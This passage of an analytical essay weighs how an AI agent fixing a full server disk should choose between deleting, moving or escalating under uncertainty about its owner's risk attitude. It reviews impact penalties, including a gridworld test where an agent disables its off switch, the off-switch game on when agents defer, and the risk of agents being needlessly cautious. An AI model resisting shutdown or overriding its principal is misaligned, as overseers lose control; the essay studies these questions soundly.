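Each Q is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for one auxiliary goal from then on. The designer divides the penalty by a scaling term, such as the agent's total ability to pursue those goals after doing nothing, then multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the task reward.

The auxiliary goals don't need to include what the principal wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, reasoning that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. Breaking factory equipment, for example, makes it harder to produce anything the equipment could make. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one after someone corrects it.

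Unlike standard relative reachability, this penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch loses no options, but it becomes much better able to pursue almost any goal than if it were switched off. Turner and colleagues wanted the penalty to discourage that.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. With 30 random auxiliary goals, the full method achieved the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability with the "never acting" baseline did so in three, and an ordinary agent with no penalty in two. But the successful agent had a perfect model of its small world. A version that learned without one failed the off-switch test, though it needed as few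 as five auxiliary goals to avoid side effects in the other four. Turner and colleagues also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains, so the results are better evidence about those two choices than about whether to measure states or goals.

### The penalties in the server case

Suppose a simplified version of the server case has only four possible futures, depending on whether the server works and whether the directory is available. Doing nothing leaves all four reachable, and so does moving the directory, if we ignore the time it takes. Deleting the directory has a 3% chance of closing off the two futures in which it is available. The relative reachability penalty for deleting it is therefore 0.03 × 2/4 × β = 0.015β.

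Deleting has a 35-point advantage on the task itself, so moving scores higher only if β is above about 2,333. A β of 2,000 would reproduce the risk-neutral owner's expected loss of 30. The threshold is about 1.17 times that β, and 1.17 is also the threshold for *w*. Choosing β for this agent means choosing how much the owner would give up to keep her archive, which depends on the risk attitude the agent doesn't know.

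The penalty would also be the same if the directory held only old temporary files, because the formula weights every future equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting futures by importance and learning the weights from people's feedback, but then the agent again needs to know what the owner values.

Attainable utility preservation would penalise deletion if one of the auxiliary goals depended on old reports. It could also penalise some ways of moving the directory. If an agent made room by giving itself permanent access to another machine, the method would penalise it for becoming better able to pursue many goals, even though the owner had lost nothing.

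Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of evaluators and adjusted the weight on the penalty after each observed success or failure. That suits an agent that makes many similar choices, but the owner of a single archive can't wait for a failure to correct the weight. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside a gridworld. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly considered side effects when evaluating language-model agents rather than when training them.

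### Drafts, copies and a record of how to undo each step

Other recent work starts from the agent's tools and sorts actions by how well someone can reverse them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes, which the middle column of this table applies to the server.

| Class | Example | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | List the files in the directory | Act |
| Restorable | Move the directory to a private disk | Act, then notify |
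| Compensable | Rent extra storage and cancel it for a small fee | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand |
| Hard to recover | Change who can log in to the server | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Delete the only copy | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. The earlier state must be fully recorded. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so without another person's help. The third condition is that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. For the server, this means copying the directory, checking that the copy is complete and readable, and only then removing the original. The agent should also write down where the files were and how to put them back.

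The same approach works for other tasks. An agent can leave an email as a draft. It can edit a staging copy of a website, which someone can review before it goes live. It can rename ten files and check the result before renaming ten thousand, so that a mistake affects only ten. It can also leave the irreversible steps until last, as *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) recommends.

Zhai and colleagues also measured what a principal gains from reversible steps when she changes her mind halfway through a task. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, their agent planned events, arranged travel and published reports while users revised their instructions. Going back only to the first step that conflicted with the new instructions gave results about as good as starting again, and wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. Every tool in the experiment came with a label for how reversible it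 was, but an agent on a real server has to work that out for itself.

Software can keep the record of steps automatically. STRATUS, a system that *POLAR* (2026) describes, keeps a stack of its completed actions so that a separate undo agent can reverse them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a similar log, which software works through backwards after an error. But if the software can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool had no side effects. The compensating action may be missing because the tool only reads data, or because nobody can reverse what the tool did. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unrecognised action as irreversible, which is the safer assumption when the principal is asleep. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says that current production systems fall furthest short of its design on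 rollback.

Saving a copy first may also do little to reduce how often an agent must ask for approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary benchmark runs and counted 1,904 points at which the agent would have had to ask. Private copies of files would have removed the need to ask at only one of those points.

### What OpenAI proposed in 2023

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gave an early version of this view as practical advice. It observes that users will almost always leave their preferences incomplete, because they don't want to describe themselves at length to get help with a task like baking a cake. It suggests that developers give agents common-sense background preferences, such as "users prefer if I don't spend their money". An agent that knows nothing specific about the user could choose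 the least disruptive actions that still achieve its goal. Users should usually be able to overrule these defaults.

Shavit and colleagues tied the amount of human review to how easily an action can be reversed. They wanted people to approve some actions beforehand, such as a large and irreversible payment. For other actions, which should be easier to reverse, they proposed a ledger that the user could read afterwards. They also suggested that an agent prepare a fallback before it starts. For example, if someone switches the agent off after it has invited two of five people to a meeting, a script could warn those two that the meeting might not happen.

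The phrase "still achieve its goal" leaves open how much chance of success the agent should give up for less disruption, and the choice between deleting the directory and moving it depends on that. The preference against spending money could also conflict with the preference against disruption if the agent could rent storage instead of touching the directory. Shavit and colleagues listed how to balance conflicting defaults as an open question.

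### Where the view runs into trouble

Doing nothing is not always a neutral baseline for measuring an agent's effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so the baseline already includes any damage a crash would cause, and the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, but admit that it is hard to define such a baseline for every task. On the server, someone has to decide whether the normal state is tonight's, with the server down, or last week's, when it was working. If a scheduled clean-up would erase the directory at midnight, an agent that compares its actions with doing nothing could treat deleting it at eleven as harmless. An agent that compares them with the starting state might cancel the clean-up, which nobody asked it to do.

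Small reversible steps can also add up to something that nobody can reverse. Suppose an agent moves 40 directories and has a 99% chance of being able to restore each one perfectly. If the failures are independent, the chance of restoring all 40 is only about 67%. Undoing a step can also erase work that other people did afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved original. This removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work in every test. A more careful method could keep the later edit when it was in a different paragraph, but when both edits were on the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. In Git, a system for tracking versions of files, their standard undo command dropped a colleague's later commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. An agent that relies on undoing its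 work therefore has to check what has changed since. Some actions can also be undone only for a limited time. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that buys a plane ticket to Japan to get ingredients for a cheesecake, and a user who notices only when it is too late for a refund.

Sharing information is even harder to undo. An agent can delete a message from a server, but it can't make the recipient forget it. Even moving the directory could do permanent harm if it contains salaries and everyone at the company can read the new disk. Whether a step is safe can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Reading a private file changes nothing, and sending a routine message may be harmless, but the message becomes a leak if it includes the file's contents. *G-CARB* (2026) therefore judges harm over the whole sequence of actions. Similarly, once the agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's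 software treats a step that can send data out as irreversible unless every destination is on an approved list.

Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count a deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, whatever happens to the stored message. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong room for a meeting, but not if it revealed a medical diagnosis. In cases between these, someone has to judge whether the harm left after a correction is acceptable, so the agent can't always classify an action without knowing something about the principal's attitude to risk. Software can at least show users which effects it can't reverse, as the system in *Task-State Governance* (2026) does before they confirm an undo.

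An agent that never did anything irreversible could not pay a supplier, submit a bid or publish a statement. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 agent tools, of which 203 change something. They labelled 115 of those 203 irreversible and only 31 fully restorable. These are draft labels, produced with AI assistance, and they may overstate how reversible the tools are. In a partial review of 148 tools, also done with AI assistance, one of the researchers rated 67 as harder to reverse than the draft did and only six as easier.

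When the task is to submit a bid, the agent can prepare it, check the figures and save everything as a draft. But if the deadline arrives while the principal is asleep, the agent has to submit the bid or miss the deadline, and she can't undo either.

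## The view that the agent should stop and escalate

When all of an agent's options are irreversible, it can still stop and escalate the choice to someone with authority to make it. In the server case, it would message the owner and leave the directory alone until she replied.

### Why the decision belongs to the principal

The main argument is that only the principal can settle how much risk she accepts. Pausing to ask leaves the decision with her, the person who would bear the loss, while any other default replaces it with, for example, a guess about her or an assumption that she is cautious. If an owner agrees to a 3% chance of losing her archive and then loses it, she took that risk herself, but if the agent deletes the directory without asking and the archive is lost, the agent took the risk for her, however good its estimate was.

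The owner may have no settled attitude to risk, which is a serious problem for an agent trying to measure it. But an agent that escalates is asking her for a decision, which she can make even if she hasn't thought about the question before, just as a patient can agree to an operation without a stable view about surgical risk in general.

The large AI developers accept this argument only in part. OpenAI expects agents to fill in unstated details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. In the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic treats checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault. But it also wants Claude to avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when someone asks for them. An agent that follows this guidance needs a way to tell when a question is worth asking.

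### Horvitz's thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave an early answer in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example is LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. It could fill in the appointment, ask the user about it, or do nothing. Horvitz compared the expected values of these options, scoring each outcome from 0 to 1. The numbers below are invented.

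| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

Acting is worth *p*, doing nothing is worth 1 − *p*, and asking is worth 0.8 whatever *p* is. The program should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 80%, and act when it is above 80%. If it couldn't ask, it should act when *p* is above 50% and do nothing when it is below.

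The thresholds depend on the circumstances. When the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted appointment window is more annoying, so the program should be more certain before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the program should act at a lower probability. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds directly, but Horvitz points out that any threshold implies values for the outcomes. An agent with fixed thresholds therefore has a built-in assumption about how bad each mistake would be for its principal.

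If the user didn't respond to a question, LookOut waited a while, apologised and disappeared. This default of doing nothing did little harm because users could open the calendar themselves. The server's owner can't restore the server while she is asleep, so she would lose the meeting if the agent did nothing.

### The off-switch game

Horvitz's method takes the value of asking as given. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains where that value can come from. In its model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person but doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. The robot can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

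If the person is rational and knows U, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0:

value of waiting = average of max(U, 0)

The value of deferring to the human is never lower than the value of acting or of switching off. It is higher whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working.

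Suppose the agent's only possible action is to delete the directory. U is then 100 with probability 97% and −900 with probability 3%. Deleting at once is worth 70, but if the owner always knew what was in the directory and always replied in time, waiting would be worth 0.97 × 100 = 97. The extra 27 comes entirely from the 3% of cases in which she would refuse.

The gain depends on her decision being a good guide to U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off. The same is true of a switch that lightning might trip. And if a phone call woke her at three, she might answer badly. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the right answer is yes or no. Waiting is then worth

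0.97 × 100 × (1 − *e*) − 0.03 × 900 × *e* = 97 − 124*e*

which is less than 70 once *e* exceeds about 22%. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes the agent's choice as one between trusting its own belief and trusting the person to choose well.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

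gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here *s* measures how strongly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and *c* is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done. The first term is larger when the robot is less sure of U. The second is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it just as often but for no reason. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the loss is greater. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

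A perfectly rational person can also be a poor guide if she knows too little. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the gain from deferring can vanish when the person lacks information that the agent has. If the agent asks whether it may free some disk space, the owner might agree without realising that she could lose the only copy of her archive. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an agent might not defer at all, because it may not value learning or, even if it does, may not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. If the owner says yes so that she can go back to sleep, the agent has good reason to doubt that her answer reflects what she prefers.

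A designer could make an agent defer more often by making it less sure of what people want, but too much uncertainty makes the agent less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who builds a robot for customers with varying preferences. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

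The game also leaves out the harm that delay can cause. The person always responds, and her answer is as useful late as it would have been earlier.

### When waiting is worth it

When delay would cause some loss, the agent should wait if the chance of a useful answer, multiplied by how much that answer would improve the outcome, exceeds that loss. A useful answer is one that arrives in time and leads to a better result than the agent would have got without it.

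Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a version of this test for language-model agents in *Value of Information*. The agent considers each answer the user might give, estimates how good its best choice would be after hearing it, and averages the results. It then subtracts both the value of its best choice without asking and a fixed penalty for the user's effort, and asks only if the result is positive. The stakes matter as well as the uncertainty, so the agent will ask more before diagnosing a disease than before guessing an animal in a game.

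The method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and penalty per question. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model was confident enough. The two exceptions occurred when the penalty was high. In one set of tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified animals for a reward of 1 and diseases for a reward of 10.

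| Cost per question | This method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the agent would have done better by asking nothing, which suggests that it overestimated the value of its questions. The formula also assumes that the user always answers, but the server's owner has only a 30% chance of answering in time.

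If the agent stops and waits, there is a 30% chance that she replies and gets a working server, worth 100, instead of the 70 from deleting the directory. That is an expected gain of 0.30 × 30 = 9. There is a 70% chance that she doesn't reply and loses the 70 that deletion was worth, which is an expected loss of 0.70 × 70 = 49. Stopping is therefore worth 30, which is 40 less than deletion. It would be better than deletion only if the chance of a reply were above 70%. In other settings, stopping can also cause harm, as when a driverless car halts in traffic.

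### Asking while working

The agent can ask without stopping if it messages the owner and starts moving the directory while it waits. The server then stays down only if the move doesn't finish in time and no reply comes, which has a probability of 0.35 × 0.70 = 24.5%. Messaging while moving has a 75.5% chance of success and so is worth 75.5, compared with 70 for deleting the directory and 30 for stopping.

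If *r* is the chance of a reply, messaging while moving beats deletion when

65 + 35*r* > 70, so *r* > 1/7

A chance of about 14% is enough because moving is worth only 5 less than deleting, while a reply adds 35. Messaging while moving is also the best option for the cautious and bold owners described earlier. For the cautious owner, with r(p) = p², it scores 57.0, compared with 42.25 for the next best option. For the bold owner, with r(p) = √p, it scores 86.9, compared with 84.9. The agent can therefore choose among these options without knowing which of the three kinds of owner it has.

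This calculation assumes that asking has no drawbacks, that any reply will settle the matter in time, and that the two chances are independent. If the network fault that slows the move also blocks the message, the agent will tend to get no reply on the nights when it needs one.

Asking usually burdens the principal at least slightly. If the message woke the owner and the harm from lost sleep exceeded 5.5, a risk-neutral owner would prefer that the agent had just deleted the directory. A more intrusive message can still be worth sending if it is more likely to get a reply. Suppose a phone call has an 80% chance of reaching her. Calling her while moving the directory is worth 65 + 0.80 × 35 = 93 before subtracting the harm of waking her, so it beats the silent message if that harm is below 17.5. But a principal who gets such calls every night may start approving requests without listening to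 them.

The assumption that a reply settles the matter is more demanding, because the owner must know whether the directory matters or know another way to free some space. Suppose she knows no more than the agent and can say only that she is risk-neutral. She would then tell it to delete the directory, an outcome worth 70 instead of 100. Messaging while moving would be worth 0.30 × 70 + 0.70 × 65 = 66.5, less than deleting at once. Most of the gain in the server case therefore comes from her knowledge of her own files. The argument that only she can settle what risk she accepts is a reason to let her decide, but in this example learning her risk attitude improves the outcome very little.

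*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) examines in more detail how an agent can ask a question and keep working. In the paper's model, several agents share one person who is available only some of the time. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can look for in old records or request from the person. Meanwhile, it can do the parts of its task that don't depend on the answer. The model has separate penalties for delaying the task, interrupting the person and using her time to answer.

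Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because the person can answer while it works, whereas searching takes time away from that work. In one of their examples, the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and the person has a 50% chance of being available in any period. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, but one with a single unit of work left should ask at once. Asking at once raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, but it is still the better policy overall. Asking few questions is therefore not a reliable sign of a good agent.

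The agent can also withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. On the server, it could ask the owner whether the directory matters, keep searching the backups, and cancel the message if it found a complete copy. When several agents are waiting for the same person, which question they should answer first depends on all the questions, so no agent can rank its own from its own task alone. In simulations, a policy that accounted for how each pair of tasks delayed one another had an average penalty 18–31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask.

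But in this model the person's answers are always correct and always arrive eventually, and an agent can't finish its task by guessing. So the model can help an agent decide when to message the owner, but not what to do if she is still asleep when time runs out.

### What a useful escalation contains

OpenAI (2025) recommends giving users the information they need to make their own informed decisions. A message that says only that the disk is full leaves the owner to investigate the problem in the middle of the night. A useful one would tell her:

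- the decision needed, which is whether the agent may delete the old directory
- the options, including the 65% chance that moving it will finish in time
- what cannot be undone, which is the deletion, with a 3% chance that this is the only copy of something valuable
- the deadline for a reply, which is hours before the meeting because restoring the server takes the rest of the night
- what the agent will do if nobody answers

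She should be able to answer in a few words. The agent should also send the message to anyone else who has the authority to decide. If a colleague on call had that authority and an independent 30% chance of replying, the chance of at least one reply would rise to 51%, and messaging while moving would be worth about 83.

To write the last item on the list, the agent again has to choose a default for when it gets no answer, and that choice depends on the risk attitude it was asking about. Suppose it can wait for a reply until the last moment when deleting the directory would still leave time to restore the server. For a risk-neutral owner, messaging her and then deleting if she doesn't reply is worth 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 70 = 79, which is more than the 75.5 from messaging while moving. For an owner who counts losses *w* times as heavily as gains, it is worth 100 − 21*w*, and moving becomes the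 better fallback once *w* exceeds about 1.17. The threshold is the same as it was before the agent could send a message, because the fallback matters only when she doesn't reply.

The choice of fallback is still close under Buchak's formula. With r(p) = p², falling back on deletion scores 58.4 and messaging while moving scores 57.0, so the cautious owner who narrowly preferred moving now narrowly prefers deletion. The chance of a reply makes losing the archive less likely, but the agent still has to choose between the same two actions if the owner stays asleep.

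The agent also cannot treat its principal's silence as consent to the fallback it announces. Telling her the plan lets her veto it only if she reads the message.

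## The view that the agent should act on its best estimate

The fourth view is that an agent whose owner never replies should estimate how people in her position usually feel about such a risk and take whichever action does best on that estimate.

One argument for this view is that caution has downsides for the principal. Suppose agents face the server case for 10,000 different owners. If they always move the directory, every archive survives, but about 3,500 owners have a server that is down at nine. If they always delete it, every server works, but about 300 owners lose something valuable. The 3,500 are easy to overlook because no agent damaged their files. Anthropic makes a related point when it warns that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe.

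The other argument is that an agent that knows nothing about its own owner's attitude to risk can still know a good deal about owners in general. An insurer can likewise set a sensible premium without knowing whether a particular driver will crash. Buchak's cautious default makes little use of this general knowledge.

### Averaging over a population

Suppose the agent has good evidence that owners fall into the three groups below. The shares are invented, and *w* is again the weight an owner gives to losses relative to gains. Moving the directory is worth 65 to each owner.

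| Share of owners | *w* | Value of deleting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 70 | Delete, by 5 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 64 | Move, by 1 |
| 20% | 2 | 40 | Move, by 25 |

Deleting is worth 62.8 on average, so the agent should move the directory even though most owners would want it deleted. The most cautious fifth would lose far more from a deletion than the majority would gain. If their *w* were 1.5 instead of 2, deleting would be worth 65.8 on average and the agent should delete. An agent that acts on its best estimate may therefore go against the majority's preference, and it can choose the cautious option without assuming that every owner is cautious.

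The agent can also update the shares. If the owner's habit of deleting old directories raised the chance that she belongs to the first group to 80%, and left 10% for each of the others, deleting would be worth 66.4. The agent wouldn't need to decide whether it "knows" her attitude, which is a difficult question for Buchak's principle.

In this example, the agent needs to know only whether the average *w* is above or below 1.17. The average is easier to estimate than one person's *w* because random errors in measuring individuals tend to cancel out, but errors that run in the same direction would still distort it. The average *w* in the table is 1.24. If a survey method understated everyone's *w* by 10%, the estimate would be about 1.12, and the agent would delete. An error of that size is quite plausible, since different ways of measuring risk attitudes disagree so much. The calculation also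 assumes that a unit of value means the same to every owner, which some theorists would dispute.

### Thoma's moral proxy problem

So far the agent has judged one choice at a time, but its developer is in effect deciding what thousands of copies will do. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks which of these perspectives should govern the design. The answer depends on whom the agent acts for, a question Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. The agent could be a proxy for the individual user or whoever would otherwise have made the choice, or for the designers or regulators who control many such choices at once.

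In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the first, and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral.

If a designer has to make 100 such choices at once, always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma thinks it would be unreasonable to always choose the first.

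Her other example is a self-driving car approaching someone who is stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing that person, while changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out two deaths. But over 100,000 such choices, staying in lane would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200, with only about a 0.7% chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250.

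The smaller the gamble's advantage, the more repetitions this argument needs. Thoma also considers a version of the rescue case in which the team has only a 34% chance of saving three people. The gamble still saves slightly more than one person on average, but over 100 rescues it has only about a 54% chance of saving more people than the safe choice. Raising that chance to 99% would take around 27,000 rescues.

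The economist Paul Samuelson noticed that people refuse a single gamble but accept a long series of the same gamble, which is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. Thoma replies that no one in her examples has to be inconsistent, because the user faces the single choice and the designer faces the series.

Thoma doesn't settle which perspective should take priority. Designing for the individual lets people who reasonably disagree about risk follow their own preferences, perhaps through a setting that each user can adjust, but it can produce overall results that are almost certainly worse. Designing for the series avoids this, but it gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make. It can also leave users feeling responsible for decisions they would never have endorsed. Thoma points out that agents are usually built to maximise the expected value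 of a stated objective, and that building them this way already means tacitly adopting the designer's perspective.

### The server case repeated

Deleting the directory beats moving it by 5 on average. If the tasks are independent, the average lead over *n* tasks is 5*n*, while the standard deviation of the lead, a measure of how far luck typically moves it, is about 177√*n*. The lead grows faster than the luck, so

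chance that always deleting gives the higher total ≈ Φ(5*n* ÷ 177√*n*) = Φ(0.028√*n*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The chance is about 81% over 1,000 tasks and 99.8% over 10,000.

Over a long enough series of tasks, caution makes little difference to someone who cares only about the total. Even a planner with the cautious function r(p) = p² would want the agent to delete every time once the series passes about 200 tasks. The total can therefore favor deleting even though the average over the population in the table favored moving by 2.2. The agent acts on an estimate in both cases, but only the average takes into account how each owner feels about her own risk.

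The argument is most convincing when all the choices in the series are made for one principal. A company with thousands of reporting servers benefits from every server that works and bears the loss of every archive that is lost, so it has good reason to judge the agent by the total. Thoma likewise accepts that an individual who very often faces a risky choice may have reason to be risk-neutral about each instance.

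### Who bears the losses

When the 10,000 servers belong to 10,000 people, about 300 of them lose an archive worth 1,000. The benefit goes to roughly 3,500 others, whose servers would otherwise have been down. Each owner still faces a 3% chance of losing her archive, however many other owners there are, so a cautious owner has no more reason to accept the risk. Thoma makes the same point about her own examples, in which imposing a policy from above doesn't change the odds of each individual choice.

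Compensation could change this. If every owner paid 30 into a common fund and the fund paid 1,000 to anyone who lost an archive, deleting would leave each of them with about 70 for certain. Even a very cautious owner would prefer that to a 65% chance of 100. But the fund works only if money can make up for the loss. It could pay to reconstruct sales figures, but it couldn't replace the only photographs of someone's late father. Without such a fund, a developer who points to the higher total is asking some owners to bear losses so that others can benefit.

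The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, as Thoma's examples do. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. For example, they might all trust a backup index that lists files nobody can restore. Repetition evens out bad luck on individual servers, but not an error that all the copies share. Suppose the true chance of destroying something valuable is equally likely to be 2% on every server or 4% on every server. Deleting is still better by 5 on average, but the chance that it gives the higher total is only about 61% over 1,000 tasks and about 50% over 10,000.

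In the worst case, all the losses occur together. Suppose a single fault has a 3% chance of making every one of the 10,000 archives the only copy. Always deleting then yields 1 million with probability 97% and loses 9 million otherwise. The planner with r(p) = p² would score that at 409,000, compared with about 647,000 for always moving. The series amounts to one large gamble, so the planner's attitude to risk matters as much as it did for a single server.

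### A default for people who never chose

American employers have faced a version of this problem with retirement savings. In many workplace plans, employees can choose how to invest their accounts, but some never do, and someone has to invest the money without knowing how much risk they would accept. The US Department of Labor's *Default Investment Alternatives Under Participant Directed Individual Account Plans* (2007) protects employers from liability for losses if they use certain defaults. They still have to choose and monitor the particular fund carefully. The rule allows three kinds of long-term default:

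- a fund that mixes stocks and bonds according to the saver's age and becomes more conservative as she gets older
- a balanced fund, with one mix that suits the plan's members as a whole
- a managed account, in which a professional adjusts the mix as the saver ages

None of these requires anyone to find out how much risk the individual saver will accept. A fund made up entirely of stocks doesn't qualify, although the Department thought one might suit young people who chose it for themselves.

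A fund designed only to preserve capital, such as a money market fund, does not either, except during roughly the first four months. Many commenters wanted such funds included, partly to protect risk-averse savers. The Department replied that the funds' long-term returns would probably be too low to give people adequate savings. It assumed that money market funds would return 1.3% a year above inflation and stocks 4.9%, before fees. After inflation and the fees it assumed, $1,000 left for 30 years would grow on average to about $1,290 in a money market fund and $3,390 in stocks.

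The Department also worried that employers would choose capital preservation to protect themselves from lawsuits, since an account that rarely shows a loss is less likely to provoke one, even if the saver ends up much poorer. A developer has a similar incentive to make its agent too cautious, since an owner whose archive has vanished is more likely to complain about the agent than one whose server is still down.

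Before the rule took effect, the Department estimated the combined effect, by 2034, of the rule and new legal provisions that encouraged employers to enrol workers automatically. The amounts are in 2006 dollars.

| Estimate for 2034 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in total account balances | $70 billion | $134 billion |
| People aged 65 or over with more pension income | 1.6 million | 2.5 million |
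| Their total gain per year | $1.3 billion | $2.5 billion |
| People aged 65 or over with less pension income | 0.6 million | 0.9 million |
| Their total loss per year | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion |

These are predictions from a model, and most of the increase in balances comes from enrolling more people. Only $5 billion to $7 billion comes from the move to riskier investments. Still, the Department accepted that some savers would lose so that more could gain, and the server owners would have to accept the same trade under the best-estimate view.

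The rule is a less direct precedent for estimating attitudes. The Department wrote that its primary goal was to increase retirement savings, "not to align default investments with individuals' levels of risk tolerance". It thought the allowed defaults would suit most people's attitudes anyway, and that anyone who found them too risky could switch to another investment without leaving the plan. An agent that followed this reasoning would start with what usually turns out best for people and use their likely attitudes mainly as a check.

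The comparison fails on the hardest part of the server case, which is that the loss could be total and permanent. A retirement fund spreads each saver's money over many investments, so one bad investment rarely ruins her, although a market crash can hurt every saver at once. She also contributes for decades, so she bears many of the gains as well as the losses. She gets a notice before the first default investment and every year afterwards, and can switch at any time. Switching won't recover what she has already lost, but it can limit further losses. The server's owner has one archive, and once the agent has deleted the only copy, she can't limit the damage.

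The four-month exception is closer to her situation. The Department let employers keep new savers' money in a nearly risk-free fund while those savers were most likely to leave the plan, so that anyone who left could get their contributions back without a loss. So even though the default was based on estimates, the rules allowed a reversible first step.

### Estimates from the wrong people

An agent can estimate attitudes accurately and still choose badly if it estimates them from the wrong group. Suppose it learns from ordinary office users, whose average *w* is 1.1, and then works for people who manage hospital records, whose average is 2. It will value deletion at 67 and delete, but each deletion is worth only 40 to the records managers, 25 less than moving the directory. A larger sample of office users would not correct the error and would make the agent more confident in its estimate.

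People who state no preference may also differ from those who do. The Department of Labor argued that the defaults would suit most savers, noting that most people who actively choose their investments hold some stocks. But by its low estimate for 2034, those active savers would be 44 years old on average and earn 160% of average pay, while savers in default funds would be 34 and earn 109%. Being younger is a reason to hold more stocks, but having less money to fall back on may be a reason to hold fewer. Reviewers asked whether lower-paid workers might be more risk-averse and so be harmed by riskier defaults. The Department answered that these workers would gain disproportionately in pension income, which might help to offset any harm, and that they could switch out of the default funds. Neither answer establishes how risk-averse these workers were. Similarly, an agent learns most easily from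 owners who adjust its risk setting, and they may differ from owners who never do.

Evidence about the right people can also mislead an agent if it comes from a different kind of choice. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In both, the riskier bet gives up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people refuse this exchange when the safer bet guarantees them $1 million, but accept it when they will probably win nothing either way. An agent that learned from the second choice would overestimate how much risk people will take when they have something secure to lose, as the owner does with her archive.

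### Rare, very large losses

An average can also hide an extreme outcome. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a lottery with a million balls, in which one ball wins about 5.5 million and every other ball loses 1. Its expected value is 4.5, even though a player would almost always lose.

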